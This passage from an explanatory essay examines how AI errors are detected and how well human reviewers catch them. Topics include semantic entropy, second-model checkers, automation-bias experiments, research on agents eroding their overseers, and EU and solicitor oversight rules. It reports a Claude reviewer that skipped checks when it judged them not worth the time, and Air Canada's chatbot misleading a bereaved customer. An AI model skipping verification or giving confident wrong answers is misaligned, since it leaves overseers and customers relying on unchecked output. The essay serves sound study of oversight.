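of them. The warranty chatbot is wrong on 9.6% of questions, so to reach a 1% error rate it must decline at least 8.7%, or 87 in 1,000. It could decline so few only if its scores put every wrong answer below every right one. In the table it had to decline 400, and the other 313 questions are the price of imperfect scores.

The assumption that future cases resemble the graded ones causes the most trouble in practice. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the answers' error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. The tests were hard, since the models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

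Kotte also tried a monitor that kept adjusting as it received the right answer to every question, including those the system had declined. It met the target in all 16 tests, mostly because it could stop answering. He proves that a method that is told only whether the answers it sent out were right cannot guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary change, unless it never answers. So when the shop changes its returns policy, a conformal threshold can keep its guarantee only if a person or some other dependable check keeps supplying correct answers.

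### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this inconsistency to detect errors without graded examples. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

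Their method samples about ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A language model or a smaller program decides whether each of two answers implies the other. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of samples in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose the chatbot says in seven of ten samples that a warranty lasts two years, in two that it lasts one year, and in one that it lasts three. The entropy of these answers is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The service declines to answer when the entropy is above a threshold.

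Researchers usually score such a detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. It also flagged some correct answers. One model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1998, but the method flagged the answer because some samples gave the exact day and others only the year.

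Later tests have been less favorable. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.60 on a different benchmark, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 0.82. The detector's designers reported the 0.82 themselves, but the 0.60 still suggests that a shop can't assume semantic entropy will score 0.79 on its own questions.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the method misses false answers a model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero, as it is for a fact the model knows well. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 16 of its answers from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. At the lower end of that range, it rated the wrong answers as safer than the right ones.

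Repeated errors are common, at least in small models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question three times. One model said all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. On questions that a model got wrong all three times, at least two of its answers agreed in 59% to 77% of cases for three of the models, and in 16% to 30% for the fourth. These shares somewhat overstate the problem because they leave out questions that a model got right once or twice, where disagreement is most useful.

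As models improve, sampling may miss a larger share of their errors. Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between tries became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If a small model makes 60 varying errors and 40 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 20 and 40, the share that sampling can't detect rises from 40% to 67%. Their largest models had about 70 billion weights and are now old. More recent evidence is mixed. Many of the errors models made on *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google researchers' test of questions that people find easy, appeared on some tries but not others, so sampling should expose them. But models often repeat the same invented package names.

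Repeated errors can also have causes outside the model. If the shop's search software keeps retrieving last month's returns policy, all ten samples will give "30 days", and further sampling won't produce the correct answer of 14 days.

Some wrong answers that look confident leave signs in the model's internal activity. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used graded answers to train a probe that predicts from this activity whether the model will be right. For one model on biomedical questions, relying only on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, left the actual error rate well above strict targets, and adding the probe brought it closer. They tested only models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and a company that rents access to a model usually can't read the internal activity the probe needs.

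### Checking answers against documents

Retrieval gives software something outside the model to check against. Companies that sell legal research tools adopted it early, and some advertised it as a cure for hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put 202 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering, and graded the replies by hand. Some questions contained a false premise, and others depended on a particular court or date. A reply counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claims. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

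Those products have changed since, so the rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still instructive. A tool can retrieve a real case that a higher court has overturned, or one from the wrong jurisdiction, and a program that only checks whether each cited case exists will miss both errors.

Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim is harder, but small models can now do it with fairly little computation. Chen and colleagues compared large language models with much smaller ones trained only to judge whether one text implies another. The small models did as well or better at filtering false claims from biographies, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Retrieval also helped. With the right reference text, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on biographies of little-known people.

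Their experiments assumed that the search had already found a text containing the answer. A real service has to find it first, and the support check doesn't test whether it did. The outdated "30 days" therefore passes. So does a reply about an opened sale item that relies on the page about opened goods, even though the page about sale items overrides it. To prevent these errors, the shop has to remove old pages and record which rule takes priority. This is ordinary office work, but each correction applies to every later reply, whereas an employee reviewing replies has to catch the same mistake each time.

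### A second model as checker

The cheapest model to use as a checker is the one that wrote the answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports how well this worked for several small models on multiple-choice tests. When Qwen-7B kept only the 80% of its science answers that it rated most likely to be right, 27% of those were wrong. When the answers were chosen by the average probability of their tokens instead, 37% were wrong. A model will tend to approve a misconception it has learned, and self-rating helped less on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The error rate there fell from 44% to 40%, and a different score based on token probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

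In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues used the same GPT-5 model to write and judge reports at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling systems. In all 100 trials, the model preferred reports written with extra data about the equipment, but every trial repeated the same task. The researchers warn that this approval may be circular, and they don't claim that the preferred reports were correct.

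A different model can check answers better than the model that wrote them, because it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They also fed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the Llama model and trained a probe on the Llama model's internal activity. On repeated errors in science questions, this probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen's own activity. A company that can't see the internal activity of the model it rents could therefore run an open model alongside it and probe that model instead.

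Suppose a second model checks the shop's 1,000 daily refunds, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 18 of the 20 and 49 (5%) of the correct ones, for 67 flags in all. If an employee reviews only these and catches 70% of the errors among them, the review costs £33.50 and stops 12.6 errors a day on average. Reviewing all 1,000 costs £500 and stops 14. Although most of its flags are wrong, the checker gives the shop nine-tenths of the benefit of a full review for about a fifteenth of the review cost.

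The calculation depends on the 18. If both models read the same outdated policy, the checker may flag none of the resulting errors, and the shop will see only false alarms. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, which may be why they invent many of the same package names. A model can also misjudge a factual claim, as people found when they checked OpenAI's grader for GPT-5. The shop should therefore measure how many of the shop's known errors the checker catches, including some that come from bad documents.

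### Checks that follow fixed rules

Some checks don't require any judgement from a model. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. With such a checker, a model that is wrong nearly all the time can still be useful. If it finds a valid proof in one attempt in 100, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The checker rejects the invalid attempts, so nobody has to read them.

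Using a checker to filter many attempts by a weak model works only if the checker almost never accepts a bad attempt. Suppose the model produces one valid proof in every 100 attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the invalid ones. It will accept the valid proof and, on average, 0.99 invalid ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If the model succeeded in 90 attempts out of 100, the same checker would accept 90 valid proofs and 0.1 invalid ones. An operator who relies on many attempts by a weak model therefore needs a much stricter checker than an operator who relies on a good model.

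Even a perfect proof checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean and leaves out a condition, the checker may accept a correct proof of a different and easier claim. Mathematicians still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

This weakness is greater in software tests, because they check a finite number of cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured its effect on models that turn English questions into database queries. The usual test runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. Suppose a manager asks how many kettles customers returned in May, and the model writes a query that counts all returns in May. If customers returned only kettles that month, both queries give the same number and the wrong one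 passes.

The researchers used this test to decide which answers were right, and set a conformal threshold to keep wrong answers to 10% of all questions. Two database experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing the test results, and concluded that the systems had answered 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions wrongly. The conformal method had kept answers that failed the test within the 10% limit, but the limit did not cover wrong answers that passed it.

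When a stricter test compared the queries on several databases, the experts still rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers it accepted. They also found nothing wrong with most of the answers it rejected. One reason was faulty reference queries, which affected an estimated 17.5% of the 508 questions. People had written these queries for a widely used benchmark, so a team that quickly writes its own tests should expect some faults too.

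Database lookups are simpler and often more dependable. Before the refund agent pays, ordinary software can confirm that the order exists, belongs to this customer and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is no more than the price. These checks would stop a £60 refund on a £40 kettle every time, and would also catch a mistyped order number that matches another customer's order. They cost almost nothing per refund. But each check covers only the condition that a programmer thought to write down. For example, a lookup that confirms a software package exists will approve one that an attacker has registered under a name that a language model invented.

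### Which services have a dependable check

Software can easily check a service when it has access to a record or rule that settles the answer. The table shows to what extent several kinds of work meet this condition.

| Work | What software can check dependably | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Programs and database queries | Results on the test cases | Cases outside the tests, and faulty tests |
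| Refunds | Order, customer, price and earlier refunds | Whether the kettle was really broken |
| Answers from company documents | Whether the cited page exists | Outdated pages and overriding rules |
| Legal or medical advice | Whether the cited cases or studies exist | Whether they apply to this person, and what the advice leaves out |

Kotte's results show a similar difference between tasks. When models extracted fields from text into a fixed format, their average error rate was 3.3%, so they could meet a 10% error target without declining anything. On one set of open factual questions they were wrong 80% of the time, and any method would have had to decline at least 78% of the questions to meet the same target. Those models were small, and leading models do much better, but the formula applies to any model, so people would still have to handle the most questions on the tasks where the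 model is weakest.

The second premise is therefore false for some services and true for others, and it can vary within one service. The shop could let its agent pay without review when the order record and the current policy settle the claim, and send the rest to an employee. The employee may still get those claims wrong. If the shop's records don't show whether a kettle arrived broken, the employee has to rely on the customer's word and perhaps a photograph, which is the same evidence the software has.

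## How well people catch the errors, and where rules require them to try

The fourth premise is that human review catches enough errors to be worth having. The refund examples used an assumed catch rate of 70%, but the rate needed depends on the loss from each error. If 2% of refunds are wrong and each review costs 50p, review saves money only if the employee catches more than 62.5% of wrong £40 refunds, or more than 6.25% of wrong £400 refunds. In recent experiments, people resisted or corrected wrong advice at rates mostly between those two figures.

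### Why people miss errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to, errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, the refund chatbot proposes a refund on an exchange-only sale item, and the employee approves it with the order record open on the screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. For example, the chatbot doesn't mention that the customer has already had a refund, and the employee doesn't check.

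Errors are also rare. At 50p a review, an employee who earns £15 an hour has two minutes for each refund. If 2% of refunds are wrong, an error comes up about every 100 minutes. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the gap between errors grows to nearly 17 hours, or more than two working days.

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports image-labelling experiments in which miss rates rose as targets became rarer. In one study, 10% of the images contained targets, and individuals missed more than half of those targets. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but in this study it increased the misses, because a majority vote misses a target when most of the voters miss it.

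Fluent, confident text plausibly makes automation bias worse, as many writers suspect, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence about the effect of how hard an output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify independently. An employee can check a refund against two documents, but a lawyer checking a legal argument may have to read a dozen cases.

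Expertise helps people catch errors, but not enough to solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, a much higher error rate than most services would tolerate.

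### Experiments with wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In a laboratory, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

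Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When the advice they got was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71% right when its advice was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access also raised confidence by about 12 percentage points, although roughly half of the advice was wrong.

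*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

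In another of the experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a chatbot's proposal would on a reviewer's screen. People who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't see it. A reviewer who can't tell whether a refund is correct should pass it to someone who can, and these results suggest that reviewers are much less likely to do that when a proposal is on the screen.

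Professionals did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model with retrieval, along with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

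The citations also had a harmful effect. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. It suggests that retrieval, which makes errors rarer, can also make the remaining ones more convincing.

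The table shows the percentage of right answers in these experiments, including versions with money at stake. The AI column for dermatology is calculated from the published counts. The film experiment has no figure for right advice because the advice was nearly always wrong.

| Task | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, laboratory | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Puzzles, online | 42% | 69% | 31% |
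| Puzzles, online, with pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Film details | 28% | – | 10% |
| Film details, with money at stake | 33% | – | 17% |

The questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians, who answered 52% of them correctly on their own. The fair baseline for the 34% is therefore 52%, not 71%.

### Advice and review are different jobs

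Participants in these experiments were answering questions with help, whereas a supervisor approves or stops what the machine proposes. Someone whose only task is to find errors may look harder for them. But the experiments contained far more errors than a good service would, which should have made the errors easier to notice.

If the dermatology decisions are treated as physicians reviewing CORA's answers, the physicians caught 34% of its errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those. But they also ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. Giving physicians the final say would therefore have lowered accuracy on these questions, from 87.5% for CORA alone to 82.6% for the physicians who used it.

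Review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. If *e* is the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones, the condition is

$$e\,c>(1-e)\,f$$

With a 2% error rate and a 34% catch rate, *f* has to be below 0.7%. A reviewer has to wrongly overrule the model less often as the model improves. A refund desk can reduce this problem by having a colleague recheck any refund the reviewer wants to refuse. Exam questions also leave out the patient, whom a real physician can examine and CORA can't.

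Some studies found less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an image-analysis AI. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all the cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. In a trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's report from the notes of those who had not, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught an error.

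Reviewing an agent is harder than reviewing an answer because much of what matters happens before the final output. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to a programming agent after seeing only what its program displayed. The agent never completed a full task, because the faults lay in code the reviewers couldn't see. It began to succeed once they could see the code.

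Participants in the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors when they read a long display of an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Clinicians may be missing most of the errors in AI-written medical notes. *One note in three* (2026) cites a preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of such notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all the automated findings are real, the clinicians missed errors in about three-quarters of the faulty notes. However, some of the findings may be false alarms, and the preprint comes from the company behind the reviewer, which has a commercial interest in its success.

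### Remedies that researchers have tested

People catch more errors when they are both paid for right answers and told at once whether they were right. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants got this feedback, along with 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% for the other participants. Because the same people got both the payment and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. A shop could pay bonuses, but it often couldn't give immediate feedback, because it won't know for weeks whether a refund was wrong.

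Warnings about particular outputs also look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This remedy depends on the other models detecting the error, so it would do little about mistakes that all the models share.

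A reviewer can also check the evidence without seeing the model's judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check factual claims that a model was unsure about. Showing only the evidence and search results raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% where the model's judgement was right, and did not lower it where the judgement was wrong. Some displays that included the model's judgement raised accuracy more when the judgement was right but lowered it when the judgement was wrong. The shop could show an employee the order record and the returns policy first, and the chatbot's proposal only after the employee has decided.

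This matters most when software selects the doubtful cases for people to review, which is otherwise an efficient use of their time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, 76 of them incorrectly. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

### Do better models get less checking?

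Li claimed in the 2023 correspondence that people verify less as accuracy improves, so the remaining errors do more harm. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check at least some of the time. However, a single survey can't show a trend, and what people report may differ from what they do.

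There are good theoretical reasons to expect checking to decline. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider workers whose effort the employer can't see and whose pay depends on how many of their final answers are right. They prove that if the pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, and workers care only about their average earnings and the effort, keeping them at a given level of effort requires an average payment of at least

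$$\frac{C}{p}$$

where *p* is the AI's error rate and *C* a constant. More complicated pay schemes based on accuracy grow more slowly, but still without limit, as errors become rarer.

Suppose a shop employee would want 30p for the effort of properly checking a refund issued by a chatbot, and that checking raises the share of errors caught from zero to 70%. The shop offers a bonus for every refund that is right. If 2% of the chatbot's refunds are wrong, checking makes a right result only 1.4 percentage points more likely, so the bonus must be at least £21 to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.2%, it must be at least £214, more than five times the value of a £40 refund.

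Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying people to find them. If the shop deliberately makes 5% of the chatbot's proposed refunds wrong and pays the employee £8.60 for each one caught, checking earns the employee 30p per refund on average, however accurate the chatbot is. The shop has to stop the planted refunds before they are paid. The theory leaves out professional pride, which presumably keeps some people checking without a bonus.

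*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related prediction on AI reviewers, so its results are not direct evidence about people. A Claude model checked drafts after being told their error rate, that each lookup took 3 minutes and that a missed error lost 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. In 96% of the reviews the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. A reviewer can therefore stop checking because it would take more time than it saves, rather than out of carelessness.

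Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described checking less when they thought little was at stake. Some also became less careful without noticing. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". People get fewer such reminders to check when a model makes fewer obvious mistakes.

So Li is probably right that better models get less checking, although a direct test would give people models of different accuracy and track their checking over months. It's less likely that the drop in checking makes things worse overall. If people stop checking entirely, more errors get through only if the error rate falls by a smaller percentage than the share of errors they used to catch. If they caught 70% of errors, a new model that makes three-quarters fewer errors lets fewer through without review than the old one did with it.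 If they caught 34%, as the physicians did, a cut of just over a third is enough. The accuracy paradox is most serious where people check well and the model improves only slightly.

### Mitchell and colleagues on the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and use agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Margaret Mitchell also co-wrote the 2021 stochastic parrots paper, but this argument doesn't depend on whether models handle meaning, and it would apply even to an agent that was nearly always right.

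One view is that people need to oversee agents while they run, because agents can take irreversible actions and no test can cover everything they might do. Current designs make this difficult. The user wants the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe, using records that grow faster than anyone can read. Repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

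In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators of a reliable system lose the practice and awareness they need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may train future agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, and supervision will get even worse.

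The evidence for these steps is uneven. The experiments on wrong advice support the claim that people supervise badly under current conditions. The claim about lost skills relies heavily on people's own reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity during essay writing. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has yet shown it happening in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

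Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers group related actions for review, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and make users record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that slow them down.

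They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers gives the objection some support, but interrupting doesn't necessarily mean catching an error.

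Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays and explanations are necessary, but not that they are enough to solve the problem. The display that made users faster and more confident without making them more accurate supports their view.

Some people expect better alignment, meaning AI that more reliably does what people want, to make oversight unnecessary. Critics respond that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't fix poor oversight if the people giving those preferences are inattentive.

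A harder objection is that their argument also counts against relying on human review at all. If people supervise badly and get worse with practice, a company might do better to restrict what its agent can do than to pay for rotations, training and planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, recommending limits on what an agent may do without approval so that people's attention goes to decisions that need it. At the travel company, employees would carefully review ten group bookings a day instead of approving a thousand ordinary ones.

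### Invented citations in court

Outside experiments, lawyers and other litigants keep citing invented cases in court filings. They do so even though a lawyer who cites one risks a penalty and public embarrassment, and checking whether a case exists usually takes a few minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,545 by early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. Between June and October it grew by about five cases a day.

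Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that an AI made up; an accusation by the other side is not enough. Most of this material is false citations, but the database also covers other invented arguments. Charlotin includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call.

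Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If there were 200,000, the database's count of 2,184 would be about 1% of them, and if there were 20 million, about 0.01%. The count also leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed or that a judge didn't mention in a decision. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more, according to MPR News. The database's growth could come from more use of AI, more alert judges or both.

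The cases do show that a responsible person's signature doesn't guarantee a check. In each one, somebody put the material before a court without catching the error. They also show that review can work when someone else does it. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every citation and doesn't assume the argument is sound. But this safeguard is better at catching errors that are easy to prove. A subtle misdescription of a real case is harder to spot and less embarrassing to the person who cited it, so such errors are probably under-represented in the database.

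### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

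These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. The European Parliament (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. A chatbot that handles refunds would not normally count as high-risk, but software that ranks job applicants generally would.

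Article 14 requires the overseer to understand the system and be able to overrule it, but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. A recruiter who has completed a training course, can override the software's ranking of applicants and knows what automation bias is could catch 70% of its errors or 5%, and the article's wording doesn't distinguish between the two. The unfinished standards could do so, for example by requiring tests with planted errors. The article also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, since oversight can also mean watching a system and stopping it when something goes wrong.

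The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person caught 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 36% of false matches would get past both, compared with 60% for one person. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the second check would help less than this.

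### What the solicitors' regulator requires

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance "Effective supervision" on 12 June 2026, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026). RPC explains that the update followed a Court of Appeal ruling, *Mazur*, that people without a solicitor's authorisation may carry out litigation tasks under an authorised person's supervision and control. The update also added material on AI.

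The SRA's later warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, connects hallucination to solicitors' existing duties to provide a competent service and ensure that work is effectively supervised. An SRA director stressed that individuals remain responsible for their work and advice whether or not they used AI, New Law Journal reported. The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

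This duty formally requires effective review, so a solicitor who submits an invented case can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a colleague read the draft. But like Article 14, it includes no measure of effectiveness, and the regulator mostly learns that supervision was ineffective after it has failed. The duty works mainly by giving solicitors a reason to find a checking method that catches errors.

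Courts can set more specific requirements than a general duty to supervise. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes an American state court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Filers then know exactly what to check, and software can do part of it. The check doesn't guarantee that the cited cases support the argument, but if people actually carry it out, it may prevent more errors than the general duty.

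### When review adds protection

Whether the shop's review protects customers depends mostly on how the shop sets it up. If one employee has to approve all 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day, they have 29 seconds for each, too little to open the order and read the policy. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot's advice was wrong, those who used it at least twice got 12% right, compared with 20% without a time limit. The employee's name would be on every refund, so the shop would have someone to blame for errors, but customers would gain little.

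The same employee could instead review only the 67 refunds that a second model flagged in the earlier example. This would leave about seven minutes for each, enough time to look at the order and the customer's photograph before seeing the chatbot's proposal. The shop would still have to make sure the employee can refuse a refund without missing a target.

A company can measure how well an employee catches errors by planting some. If the employee catches 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. That would clearly justify reviewing every £400 refund at 50p each, but not necessarily every £40 refund, because the break-even catch rate there is 62.5%, which falls within that range. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including those that come from an outdated policy page, or the test will overstate the catch rate.

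Blame can improve safety if it falls on someone who can change how the work is done. A solicitor can look up every citation before filing, and a shop's owner can hire more reviewers or limit the chatbot to small refunds. An employee who has 29 seconds to review each refund can't make changes like these.

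## What has happened when services ran with little supervision

Some organisations have already let chatbots and agents answer customers, run shops and renew prescriptions with little or no human review. Their experience shows which mistakes led to losses and whether hallucination caused those mistakes. It can't provide an error rate, because the news mostly covers the wrong answers.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

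Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied within a week and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

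Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, whose decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out these facts. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

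Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Li, by contrast, wanted chatbots to remind users to verify the chatbots' answers. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development, because earlier law had dealt with tools that companies programmed in advance.

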